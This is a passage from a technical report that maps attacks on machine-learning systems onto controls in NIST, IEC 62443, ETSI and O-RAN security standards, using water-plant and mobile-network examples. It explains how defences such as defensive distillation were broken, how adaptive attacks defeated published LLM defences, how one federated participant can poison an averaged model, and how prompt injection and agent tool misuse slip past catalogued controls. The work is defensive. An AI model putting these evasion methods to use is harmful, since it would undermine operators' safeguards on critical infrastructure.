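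When fully implemented, the control deals with T-AIML-MP-01 almost completely, but it does almost nothing about poisoned training data, because a hash computed after the poisoning matches the poisoned data. The neighbouring control SI-10, on input validation, has a similar limit. Its guidance covers checks on character sets, lengths, numerical ranges and acceptable values, but somebody who wraps a vibration sensor in foam produces readings that pass all of them.

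MITRE's 2025 SAFE-AI framework starts with attack techniques from the ATLAS knowledge base and maps them to controls in the same catalogue, SP 800-53. It divides an AI system into four parts: the environment in which it runs, the AI platform and tools, the model and the data. An analyst using this approach for the water plant would start with ATLAS's technique for poisoning training data, place it under data, and look for controls that act on it. These would include SI-7, which protects the stored copy, and SR-4, the provenance control, which requires the organisation to document where components and data come from.

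Neither would stop a contractor with legitimate access from labelling faults as normal readings. An analyst who starts from the threat is likely to notice this, while one who only fills in the blanks of SI-7 may never think of the contractor. It makes sense to use the threat-first mapping to decide which controls matter and the overlay to word them so that an assessor can check them. People using a mapping are tempted to treat a threat as solved once it has a control number beside it, so the analyst should write a sentence explaining what the control does to the attack.

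### IEC 62443 and the model in the plant

A privately owned water plant is more likely to use IEC 62443. Part 3-3 (2013) groups its system requirements under seven foundational requirements. None of the seven mentions machine learning, but most still give the model some protection.

| Foundational requirement | What it gives the monitoring model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification and authentication control | Separate accounts for engineers and for the retraining program | An authorised contractor who sets false labels |
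| 2. Use control | Limits on who can change the model or the threshold, and records of who did | Misuse of permitted queries |
| 3. System integrity | Checks on stored files, messages and inputs | Plausible false readings |
| 4. Data confidentiality | Encryption of training data and parameters | Data that leaks through the model's answers |
| 5. Restricted data flow | A separate network zone for the model | Bad data on a permitted connection |
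| 6. Timely response to events | Monitoring and access to logs | Wrong answers that trigger no security event |
| 7. Resource availability | Protection against overload, and backups | A backup of a model that was already poisoned |

Plant owners choose how strictly to apply these using security levels from 1 to 4, each defined by the threat it should withstand. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 covers those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation. Owners set a target level for each zone of the plant and buy components that can meet it.

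The levels are based on the assumption that a harder target needs a more capable attacker, which holds for passwords and network filters but often fails for models. Wrapping a sensor in foam takes no special skill and very little money, so the attack belongs at level 2 or below. Yet the requirement for input validation (SR 3.5) is the same at all four levels, and a system can meet every level 4 requirement without being able to detect the foam. A buyer who asks for a higher level to protect a model will get stronger authentication and better logs, which are useful, but no more resistance to evasion.

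SR 3.6, "Deterministic output", requires the ability to put outputs into a predetermined state when an attack makes normal operation impossible. It was meant for equipment such as valves and motors, but it is also useful when a model controls that equipment. If a model controls a pump's speed, the plant can define a safe speed and have a simple program switch to it when the model's commands become erratic or stop arriving. Deciding when to switch is difficult, because a deceived model sends orderly commands at the usual rate. The program therefore needs its own pressure or temperature limits, checked with sensors that the model doesn't use.

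IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones with similar security needs and treats the connections between them as conduits that the owner has to protect. If the monitoring model sits in a zone outside the control network and receives only copies of the readings, an intruder who takes over the model's computer still has no path to the pumps. This works as long as the model's output is only advisory. If the model adjusts the pumps directly, it needs a conduit back into the control network, and a successful evasion attack can then change how the pumps run.

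Government agencies have addressed that decision more directly than the standard does. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the usual name for computers that control physical equipment. Under the guidance, owners should understand the risks of AI, consider whether a given use in the plant justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe arrangements. IEC 62443 helps least with judging whether a use justifies its risks, because its requirements begin once the owner has decided what to connect. A plant reduces the evasion risk more by keeping its model advisory and training operators to run the pumps without it than by moving from level 2 to level 4.

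## Adding controls that ordinary software does not need

Ordinary software controls don't stop a subscriber's own phone from sending false reports to the stadium xApp. *Misconfiguration in O-RAN* (2024) notes that securing the interfaces and the access to models and data may prevent poisoning and attacks through APIs, but adversarial attacks from phones remain possible. An attacker who knows very little about how the network uses machine learning can still use a phone to disturb, for example, a model that forecasts the quality of a radio channel. Controls against such attacks have to change the model, its training data or its outputs.

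### The Alliance's two lists

Twelve of the 14 AI/ML items that the O-RAN ALLIANCE listed in February 2026 go beyond ordinary access control and integrity protection. The table shows which of them were already on the alliance's March 2025 list.

| Measure | First listed | Attack it usually addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Secure data sourcing, sanitization and transformation | 2025 | Poisoning, evasion |
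| Data poisoning prevention | 2025 | Poisoning |
| Adversarial training | 2025 | Evasion |
| Differential privacy | 2025 | Membership inference |
| Model splitting | 2025 | Theft of a stored model |
| Feature selection training | 2025 | Evasion, leaks of training data |
| Model distillation | 2026 | Unclear |
| Model agility via retraining | 2026 | Poisoning, evasion |
| Model ensemble methods | 2026 | Poisoning, evasion |
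| Explainable models | 2026 | Poisoning, backdoors |
| Energy and latency obfuscation | 2026 | Leaks through timing or power use |
| Robust AI/ML models | 2026 | Evasion |

The third column follows common usage in research, because the Alliance's summaries don't pair measures with threats. The Alliance gives its own mapping of threats to requirements in Annex D of the specification.

The list grew over the intermediate editions. Version 13.0 added AI/ML requirements, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *76 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2025*, and a companion study gained a table of controls recommended for the binding text. Version 14.0 added dependency checks and continuous security monitoring for models, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026). Version 8.0 of the threat analysis, released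 in the same batch, added evasion threats, which should fill out the thin evasion chapter of version 5.0. The O-RAN ALLIANCE mentions no change to the AI/ML requirements in version 15.0, from July 2026.

All these descriptions, and the following account of the measures, are based on the Alliance's summaries, which don't include requirement numbers, settings or thresholds. A supplier needs the exact wording of the full specifications, which are free to download, before promising to conform to them.

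### Cleaning the data

To sanitize training data, a developer removes records that look wrong. Suppose a mobile network cell near a stadium usually serves 500 phones, with a standard deviation of 150. A common filter discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, here above 950 or below 50. The filter catches crude poisoning and takes almost no computing time. It also discards match days, when 4,000 phones connect, even though the operator bought the model to handle those days. The developer can set separate limits for match days, but someone then has to decide which days count as match days.

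These limits do not stop an attacker who stays within them. The rule that no data source may supply more than 2 percent of the rows is weak protection for match hours, because one three-hour match every two weeks accounts for only 3 of 336 hours, or about 0.9 percent of the rows. If a compromised source supplies its full 2 percent and labels every row as a match hour, its false records outnumber the genuine ones by more than two to one. The operator should therefore also apply the cap to each cell and each kind of hour.

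Transformation rounds or smooths inputs to remove small malicious changes before the input reaches the model. The autoencoder in the experiment by Groen and colleagues is a more elaborate version. Transformation takes little computation, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can choose a change large enough to survive it.

"Data poisoning prevention" is a different kind of item because it names a goal rather than a technique. A developer could pursue it with sanitization, caps, ensembles or all three.

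### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer first alters each training record in the way that misleads the model most and then trains on the altered version. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of { max over δ ∈ Δ of L(f(x + δ, θ), y) }

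As before, θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss; Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. The inner maximum searches for the allowed change δ to a record x, with correct label y, that produces the largest loss. The outer minimum adjusts θ to make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. Training alternates between the two, so the developer in effect attacks the model at every step and then adjusts it to resist the attack.

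Developers cannot compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximate it by changing the input in several small steps, each in the direction that increases the loss. With ten such steps, each training update needs about eleven times the usual computation. Running the finished model takes no extra computation, which suits an xApp that has to answer within milliseconds.

The evidence for adversarial training is better than for most defences, though the results are modest. On a standard set of small colour photographs, an ordinary model classified about 95 percent correctly without an attack and almost none under attack. The adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues classified 87 percent correctly without an attack and about 46 percent under the strongest attack they tried. Six years later, the best model, described by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues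 (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74 percent under attack, using far more computing power and generated training data.

The method needs a different limit on δ for radio measurements. Image researchers limit δ to changes too small for a person to notice, but nobody looks at the reports from 4,000 phones, and a phone under an attacker's control can report any value the format allows. The realistic limit is the number of phones the attacker controls, so Δ might allow arbitrary reports from 1 percent of the phones, leaving the other reports unchanged. If a supplier uses the image researchers' limit and trains against tiny errors in every report, the xApp will withstand an attack that nobody has a reason to carry out.

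### Differential privacy and membership inference

Differential privacy limits how much one record can influence what a program releases, which it achieves by adding random noise. The Alliance's research group has published a detailed treatment by engineers from Rakuten, Nokia and Qualcomm, who write for themselves and not for the Alliance. Adharapurapu, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Research Report on Data Privacy-Preserving Techniques for O-RAN*, use the standard definition. A randomized program K gives ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one element, and any set S of possible outputs,

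Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

A common relaxation adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side. (This δ is unrelated to the change to an input in adversarial training.) A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

The bound on membership inference follows directly. Let D₁ contain the record an attacker is interested in and D₂ lack it, and let S be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability of S under D₁ is then the true-positive rate, the chance of recognizing a real member. Under D₂ it is the false-positive rate, the chance of wrongly accusing a non-member. Therefore

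true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Suppose δ is negligible and the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1 percent:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1 percent |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7 percent |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4 percent |
| 4 | 54.6 | 55 percent |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit (the formula gives 2,981 percent) |

Suppose the rival who wants to identify the compressor maker's customers tests 1,000 factories, of which 100 are customers. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the test wrongly names nine of the 900 non-customers. With ε = 1, it finds fewer than three real customers on average, so more than three quarters of the factories it names are not customers. With ε = 8, the inequality would allow it to find all 100. Applying the definition to the "non-member" answers lowers that limit to 99.97 percent, which protects the compressor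 maker no better in practice.

This limit applies to the best possible attack. Real attacks usually do worse, so a model trained with ε = 8 may resist every attack anyone has tried on it. But the compressor maker is then relying on experience with known attacks, as with other defences, and loses the main advantage of differential privacy, a proof that also covers attacks not yet invented.

A stated ε is meaningful only if the reader knows what counts as an element and how often the program releases something. If each factory contributes records from 50 machines and ε = 1 protects a single machine's record, the guarantee for the whole factory weakens to ε = 50. Adharapurapu and colleagues point out that privacy losses add up across releases, so eight releases at ε = 1 use a total budget of 8. They also warn that the accounting has to stay correct when data pass from one vendor's software to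 another's.

Because privacy loss adds up across answers, it matters where the developer adds the noise. *A Brief Survey of Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) Security* (2023) describes differential privacy as noise in the prediction result. The xApp that answers 345,600 requests a day would then use up some of its privacy budget with each answer. Even at ε = 0.001 per answer, simple addition gives a total of about 346 after one day. If the developer instead adds the noise during training, the finished model can answer any number of queries without further privacy loss for the training records. The usual method computes how each record would change the parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds noise to the sum of the changes.

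For federated learning, Adharapurapu and colleagues recommend adding the noise to the model updates while a server combines them. This usually preserves more accuracy than adding noise to the raw data, but if the server adds the noise, every site has to trust it. The drawbacks they list include longer training, higher memory use and added delay, and the delay matters for the fast controller. Noise can also make network statistics and forecasts less accurate and cause more false alarms in anomaly detection.

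Differential privacy doesn't protect against evasion or the copying of a model's function. It protects individual records rather than facts about the whole dataset, so an operator that wants to hide its total traffic needs a different control.

### Distillation, a defence that failed

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the teacher, and then trains a second, the student, on the teacher's answers. These answers are probabilities, such as 90 percent "quiet cell" and 10 percent "busy cell", which contain more information than a label alone. Developers mostly use distillation to get a smaller, faster model.

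In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used distillation as a defence against evasion. A network computes a score z for each class and gives the class a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. They trained both the teacher and student models at a high temperature, then used the student at T = 1. On one of the networks they tested, the attack's success rate fell from 95 percent to below 0.5 percent.

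The arithmetic shows why the defence worked at first and later failed. At T = 20, a student that gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10% has scores about 44 apart. At T = 1, the same scores give the second class a probability of less than one in 10¹⁸. Small changes to the input then barely change the output, so an attacker who relies on the slope of the loss function has almost none to follow. But the misleading inputs still exist. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used the scores instead of the probabilities, where the slope is intact, and their attacks succeeded every time on networks with and without the defence.

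Six years later, *A Brief Survey of Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) Security* still listed defensive distillation among the ways to make a model more tolerant of malicious inputs, and "model distillation" entered the Alliance's list in 2026. If the Alliance means the 2016 defence, suppliers will be implementing a technique known since 2017 not to stop a competent attacker. If it means a smaller model, the xApp will run faster, which may help against overload but is otherwise an ordinary engineering choice. It could also mean a privacy technique in which several teacher models vote on each answer, the developer adds noise to the votes, and only the student model is released. That can give a real privacy guarantee, but the guarantee comes from the noise, so the supplier would still have to state an ε.

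Model extraction is distillation by an attacker, who trains a student model on the outputs of someone else's model. If a requirement mentions distillation without naming a threat, a tester can check only that a second model exists.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

The failure of defensive distillation is typical. Researchers propose a defence, test it against existing attacks and report good results, and then others design an attack specifically for that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed such attacks for 12 published defences of language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences.

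The result doesn't carry over directly to a radio controller, because language models accept almost any text, while an xApp accepts a few dozen numbers and an operator can limit how often an outsider gets to try. It's still a good reason to discount any figure measured with attacks older than the defence. Vassilev and colleagues name three classes of defence against evasion that have held up comparatively well: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. Of these, the Alliance's list names only adversarial training. Randomized smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of the same input and takes the most common answer, which yields a guarantee for small changes to the input. Formal verification proves properties of a network mathematically but is hard to apply to large networks.

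*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) reports that the available Open RAN solutions are still incomplete, both in providing interfaces that meet all O-RAN requirements and in the capacity to test the infrastructure. Few operators could therefore try an adaptive attack on a complete network.

### Ensembles and retraining

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, usually by vote. To limit the effect of poisoning, the developer can train each model on a separate part of the data. Suppose the stadium operator splits its data into 11 parts, trains 11 models and gets a vote of 9 to 2 that a cell is quiet. A poisoned record affects only the model trained on its part, so poisoning any three parts can change at most three votes. Even then, the majority would be 6 to 5 for quiet, however the poison was designed. Reversing the decision would require changing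 a fourth vote.

This guarantee depends on how the operator divides the data. A compromised source with 2 percent of the rows can change only one model's vote if each source's rows are kept together, but it reaches all 11 models if the rows are distributed at random. Dividing the data also makes answers somewhat less accurate, because each model learns from an eleventh of it, and the controller has to run 11 models instead of one.

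Ensembles are much weaker against evasion. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so an input that misleads one often misleads the others. An attacker can also look for a change to an input that misleads all of them at once.

"Model agility via retraining" presumably means replacing the model regularly, so that an attack prepared on a stolen copy no longer works. This helps only a little if the new model makes the same mistakes as the old one. Retraining is more useful after an incident, once the operator has removed the poisoned rows. If the model is retrained on a fixed schedule, each retraining gives an attacker a new opportunity to poison the data.

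### Hiding and explaining the model

Developers usually split a model by running its first layers on one machine and the rest on another, so that a thief who copies one file gets only part of the model. Splitting does not stop a customer from copying the model's behaviour through queries. The intermediate values must cross the network and can reveal the inputs, so the operator must encrypt the link. Sending them also takes time, and a 2-millisecond trip uses a fifth of the fastest control loop's cycle. Computing on encrypted data would hide more, but Adharapurapu and colleagues put one step of its most general form at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, which is too slow for fast decisions.

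Feature selection means training on fewer inputs. If the stadium xApp uses the base station's measurements and ignores what phones report about themselves, the phone sending false reports loses most of its influence. The model may also lose accuracy, since phones can report things about their connections that the base station can't measure. The security benefit depends on which inputs the developer drops, because removing inputs an attacker can't reach makes the model worse without making it safer.

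Energy and latency obfuscation addresses leaks through a model's energy use and response time. If a model takes 2 milliseconds for easy inputs and 3 for hard ones, an outsider who times the answers learns something about the inputs or the model's structure. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds does not hide this 1-millisecond difference from an attacker who can average 400 answers to the same kind of input, because averaging shrinks the uncertainty to 5/√400 = 0.25 milliseconds. Collecting that many answers takes 100 seconds at four a second. Holding every answer back until a fixed time has passed works much better, though it makes every answer as slow as the slowest.

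The list includes explainable models for a different purpose, to let engineers see what a decision depends on. If an explanation shows that the xApp favours one cell because of a match calendar on a day without a match, they can investigate. This works for a model that poisoning has distorted in general, but it works badly for a backdoor, because the explanations look normal until the trigger appears and a reviewer doesn't know which trigger to try.

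### Measures that work against each other

If a supplier applies the whole list to one model, some controls will undermine others. The best-known conflict is between privacy noise and accuracy, and it is worst for rare cases. Noise that hides whether one factory was in the data also hides an unusual fault that occurred only in that factory. At ε = 1, a model built to detect rare faults may be of little use.

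Explaining a model's answers makes it harder to keep the model secret. Take a simple model that multiplies each of 20 inputs by a weight and adds the results to a constant. An outsider who sees only the answers needs 21 well-chosen queries to work out all 21 numbers. If each answer comes with an explanation of how strongly every input counts, one query is enough. Explanations don't reveal a large network this completely, but they still make it easier to copy. The operator can avoid most of the problem by showing explanations to its own engineers but not to customers.

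Adversarial training can weaken privacy. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that such defences increased an attacker's advantage in membership inference by up to 4.5 times. This makes sense because the training forces the model to give the right answer for inputs near each training record as well as for the record itself, so each record has more influence on the model. A supplier who adopts adversarial training to resist evasion attacks may therefore have to add differential privacy to protect customers' data, and lose accuracy to both defences.

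Obfuscation conflicts with saving energy because the dummy calculations that even out power consumption use extra power. The O-RAN ALLIANCE also added several energy-saving use cases in the same batch of documents as version 14.0. Obfuscation can also interfere with monitoring, because the O-RAN ALLIANCE requires alarms for abnormal resource use, and a model that always appears equally busy will not trigger them. The operator can record the true computing time internally before the padding is added, but has to plan for this.

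An engineer therefore has to choose among the machine-learning measures, starting from the threats that matter for the particular model. These measures don't form a baseline like encryption, logging and access control, which an engineer can apply together to one system with little harm.

### A technique without a threshold

If the binding text is as brief as the summary and requires only that "the supplier shall use adversarial training", a supplier could choose settings that do nothing and still conform.

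| Measure | A setting that satisfies the words | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The allowed change δ is close to zero | Ordinary training |
| Differential privacy | ε = 1,000 | No useful limit on membership inference |
| Ensemble | Three models trained on the same poisoned data | Three votes for the wrong answer |
| Retraining | Once in ten years | Nothing in the meantime |
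| Latency obfuscation | A random delay of one microsecond | A few more measurements for the attacker |
| Explainable model | A chart in a file that nobody opens | A larger file |

Few suppliers would weaken a control's settings out of malice. More often, an engineer with a deadline starts with strong settings, sees accuracy fall, and weakens them until the model performs well again. Such a requirement sets no limit on how far the engineer can weaken them.

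The weakness can also affect the risk ratings. In version 9.0 of the threat analysis, from July 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE changed its method to explicitly record the risk remaining after the applicable security requirements. If one of these requirements names a technique but no minimum setting, an analyst could lower a rating even though the networks are no safer.

A buyer could instead require an outcome. For the stadium, the requirement could be that the xApp's decisions never push a cell above 90 percent of its capacity while 1 percent of the phones report false values. The supplier could then choose whichever defences help, such as adversarial training, an ensemble or a plain output check. The last item on the Alliance's list, "Robust AI/ML models", is closer to an outcome requirement, but it specifies no attack and no measure of success, so it is as easy to satisfy as the techniques.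 A good outcome requirement also needs a test that both sides accept, which is harder to write than a list of techniques.

Drafters have reasons not to specify values for the privacy parameters ε and δ. Adharapurapu and colleagues observe that suitable privacy settings depend on the kind of data and on whether the recipient is inside or outside the operator's company. They describe choosing a privacy budget as a repeated process of allocating, testing and refining, in which the operator weighs regulation, the data's sensitivity and usefulness, and the likely attackers. They think standards bodies and industry groups still need to work together to agree on values. A single number for all of Open RAN would be too strict for a count of active users inside the operator's own network and too lax for location patterns sold to an outside company. Suppliers would also tend to treat the number as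 a target and do no more than meet it.

Any number goes out of date as attacks improve, but that is a weaker reason to omit numbers here than in most standards, because the Alliance revises its security documents often enough to correct a bad value within months. The point about different uses is stronger, but it only justifies letting the operator choose the value, not leaving the choice unrecorded.

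NIST's SP 800-53 already includes controls with blanks for each organization to fill in, and the same format would work here. An Open RAN requirement could require the supplier to state, for every model trained with differential privacy, the values of ε and δ, what counts as one element, and the period the privacy budget covers. For adversarial training, the supplier would state the set of changes Δ, the reason for choosing it, and the model's accuracy with and without an attack. The operator would then accept or reject the values for its own use. This would add little work for the supplier, since its engineers must choose nearly all of these values before training starts.

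## Finding the threats a catalogue leaves out

Requirements cover only the threats their drafters considered, so a supplier can record every setting of every defence and still be unprotected against prompt injection. To find the missing threats, an engineer needs a threat list compiled by someone other than the catalogue's drafters. The O-RAN ALLIANCE uses its own threat analysis to decide which requirements to write, so comparing the two would show few gaps even if both omitted the same attack.

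### A procedure for the check

1. Choose the reference list before reading the catalogue, and note its edition. NIST's taxonomy of March 2025 is a good base because it serves every sector. MITRE ATLAS adds newer techniques, especially ones involving AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software.
2. Write down what counts as covered, partly covered and absent.
3. Name a clause for every score. For "absent", name the closest clause that failed.
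4. Have two people score everything separately, then compare.
5. Publish the scores with the editions of both documents.

For the scoring rule, a control acts on a threat if it prevents the attack or failure, detects it or limits the damage.

- Covered: a binding clause acts on the threat.
- Partly covered: a clause acts on the threat but is only a recommendation, works against only some versions of it, or is so general that a supplier could meet it without considering this threat.
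- Absent: no clause acts on the threat, even if one mentions it.

Two scorers will agree on some cells by luck, so the plain share of matching scores is too flattering. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two people score 48 cells, each gives 13 "covered", 27 "partly covered" and 8 "absent", and they agree on 40. Then p_o is 0.83, p_e is (13/48)² + (27/48)² + (8/48)² = 0.42, and κ is about 0.71, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. The eight disputed cells are more useful than κ because each one identifies a clause that two careful readers understood differently.

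### Twelve threats, four catalogues

The table below shows one person's scores, before comparison with a second person's. Ten of its threats come from the NIST taxonomy and one, the misuse of tools, comes from ATLAS. Neither source lists loss of accuracy without an attacker, because both cover only attacks.

The O-RAN column uses the item names in the O-RAN ALLIANCE's February 2026 summary of version 14.0, plus the model dependency checks it announced for that version. Checking the full requirement texts could change some scores. The NIST column uses SP 800-53, release 5.2.0, because the August 2025 concept paper for the AI overlays describes their subjects but contains no finished controls. In this column, a control counts as binding once an agency has selected it. The last column uses only part 3-3 of IEC 62443, from 2013.

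| Threat | O-RAN, version 14.0 | ETSI EN 304 223 | NIST SP 800-53 | IEC 62443-3-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data or labels | Covered: data poisoning prevention | Covered: 5.2.1-4.1 | Partly: SR-4, SI-7 | Partly: SR 3.4 |
| Backdoor in a purchased pre-trained model | Partly: model dependency checks | Partly: 5.2.3-3 | Partly: SR-4 | Absent: SR 3.2 |
| Malicious updates in federated learning | Partly: model authentication | Partly: 5.2.1-2 | Partly: IA-9 | Partly: SR 1.2 |
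| Altered parameter file | Covered: model integrity | Covered: 5.2.1-2 | Covered: SI-7 | Covered: SR 3.4 |
| Evasion through altered data | Covered: adversarial training | Covered: 5.1.2-2 | Partly: SC-8 | Partly: SR 3.1 |
| Physical change to what a sensor measures | Partly: adversarial training | Partly: 5.1.2-2 | Partly: SI-22 | Absent: SR 3.5 |
| Model extraction | Partly: model splitting | Covered: 5.2.2-2, 5.2.1-4.2 | Partly: AC-23 | Partly: SR 4.1 |
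| Membership inference and inversion from a model's answers | Covered: differential privacy | Partly: 5.2.5-4 | Partly: SI-19(6) | Absent: SR 4.1 |
| Inputs that use up computing time | Covered: alarms for abnormal resource use | Partly: 5.2.2-2 | Covered: SC-6 | Covered: SR 7.1 |
| Prompt injection | Absent: API input validation | Partly: 5.1.2-2 | Absent: SI-10(6) | Absent: SR 3.5 |
| Misuse of tools by an agent | Partly: least-privilege authorization | Partly: 5.1.2-6 | Partly: AC-6 | Partly: SR 2.1 |
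| Loss of accuracy without an attacker | Partly: retraining | Partly: 5.4.2-2 | Absent: SI-4 | Absent: SR 6.2 |

The totals depend heavily on how the analyst treats partial coverage:

| | O-RAN | ETSI | NIST | IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Partly covered | 6 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Absent | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Coverage if "partly" counts | 92% | 100% | 83% | 58% |
| Coverage if "partly" counts as none | 42% | 33% | 17% | 17% |

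ETSI's standard covers all twelve threats under the generous count, which ranks it first, and a third of them under the strict count, which ranks it second. More than half of the 48 scores are "partly", so a coverage percentage is nearly meaningless unless the scoring rule is published with it.

The scores also depend on which edition is used. If the O-RAN column were scored on TS 104 104, ETSI's older copy of the Open RAN catalogue, it would lose at least the "covered" scores for poisoning, evasion and membership inference, leaving at most two "covered" scores.

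A second scorer would probably dispute ETSI's score for prompt injection. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines as attempts to manipulate a model through "specially crafted inputs" so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. Hidden instructions in a service report fit that definition, which supports a score of "covered". The score could also be "partly", because a supplier could test its model with altered numbers or images, never try a hidden instruction, and still claim to meet the provision. Changing this score would bring ETSI level with O-RAN under the strict count.

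"Covered" also doesn't reflect how strong a defence is, so adversarial training gets the same score at any setting. The table gives all threats equal weight, although a pump maker that uses no language models can ignore two of them. For that company, the strict result would be 5, 4, 2 and 2 out of ten.

All four catalogues cover an altered parameter file, and three cover inputs that use up computing time. These two threats are the most like ordinary intrusion and overload. Six other threats are not fully covered in any of the catalogues.

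### The six weakest rows

The introduction to ETSI's standard lists prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, but none of the provisions mention it. The provisions do require an audit trail of prompts (5.1.2-3) and recommend logging changes to system prompts (5.2.4-3), which are the developer's standing instructions to the model. Logging these changes reveals whether an insider has altered the system prompt, but it doesn't detect an instruction that a subcontractor hides in a service report, because the system prompt stays the same.

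The input validation control in SP 800-53 has an enhancement called "Injection Prevention", SI-10(6). Its guidance recommends interfaces that keep data separate from commands, or special characters that mark data as untrusted. These methods work for databases but not for language models, so the table marks the enhancement as absent despite its name.

None of the 37 machine-learning entries in version 5.0 of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat analysis covers prompt injection either. This hardly matters for an xApp that reads signal measurements. But in February 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE expanded its use cases to include "intent-driven management services", which let an operator state a goal and have the network determine the settings. An operator who used a language model to translate such goals, and let it read trouble tickets for context, would expose the management layer to prompt injection.

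**Misuse of tools** gets the same score everywhere because all four catalogues rely on least privilege. ETSI's version is the most specific: where an AI system interacts with other systems, developers and operators must grant it only the permissions it needs and assess the risks of those permissions (5.1.2-6). This keeps a maintenance assistant away from the pump controls, but the assistant could still mark every overdue inspection as complete, since its job is to update inspection records. To guard against this, a plant could require a person to approve any change to a safety inspection, or block more than ten changes an hour. ETSI only recommends that designers make human oversight possible (5.1.4-1), and requires technical measures for it only where somebody has already chosen oversight as a risk control (5.1.4-3).

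**Physical changes** to what a sensor measures get past controls on stored and transmitted data. The most useful control in the table is SI-22 in SP 800-53, which requires an organization to name alternative sources of information and switch to them when the main source is corrupted. If somebody wraps a pump's vibration sensor in foam, the plant could use the pump's power consumption instead. But someone first has to notice that the vibration readings are wrong, so the score is "partly".

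In a mobile network, the antennas are the sensors. The O-RAN ALLIANCE describes radio jamming and spoofing under T-RADIO-01 and tampering with a model's input under T-AIML-EV-01, but doesn't connect the two. An attacker could transmit just enough interference to make one cell look worse than it is, so an xApp on the network's controller moves phones elsewhere. An analyst of radio threats might dismiss this because service continues, and an analyst of model threats might miss it because nobody has broken into the controller. In notes to T-RADIO-01, the Alliance says equipment makers still need to develop ways to alert the operator to such attacks, and that 3GPP had studied digital signatures against false radio signals without reaching agreement.

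The Alliance's analysis covers purchased pre-trained models under several entries, including backdoors in the supply chain (T-AIML-SC-03) and in models that developers adapt to new tasks (T-AIML-TL-04), but the controls are weak. ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use (5.2.3-3). This would expose a model that performs worse than its supplier claims, but it is much less likely to expose a backdoor. Suppose one normal picture in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the evaluation uses 10,000 pictures. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10 percent. Even then, the evaluator would see one wrong answer among 10,000 and probably treat it as an ordinary mistake.

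A dependency check, like a bill of materials, helps detect a backdoor in a model only after someone else has discovered it. Until then, the check confirms only that the operator has the model they meant to buy.

Attacks on federated learning show why authentication isn't enough. Suppose 20 water plants train a model jointly, and a server averages their updates. Nineteen plants send a value of about 1 for some parameter. An attacker who controls the twentieth can bring the average to about −1 by sending −39, since (19 − 39)/20 = −1. Authentication doesn't stop this because the update has a valid signature from a genuine member.

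If the server took the median instead of the average, the result would stay within the range of the honest values, but the server would also ignore a plant whose pumps really are different. Limiting the size of each update instead would still let an attacker push the model a little in every round. The Alliance includes malicious updates in its threat analysis (T-AIML-MP-04), yet none of the 14 AI/ML items in its summary mentions federated learning. ETSI, SP 800-53 and IEC 62443-3-3 have no clause on how to combine updates.

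**Loss of accuracy without an attacker**, often called drift, happens when conditions change but the model isn't updated. Suppose a pump normally vibrates at 2.0 millimetres per second and the alarm sounds above 2.6. A fault that adds 0.8 brings the reading to 2.8 and triggers the alarm. After a mechanic fits better bearings, normal vibration falls to 1.5, and the same fault brings the reading to only 2.3, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

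ETSI's recommendation on log analysis (5.4.2-2) sensibly treats drift and poisoning together, since an operator who sees accuracy fall can rarely tell at once which one caused it. Regular tests on known faults would reveal both. This gap is probably the easiest of the six to close, because replacing "should" with "shall" would change ETSI's score to "covered".

### Why drafters miss threats

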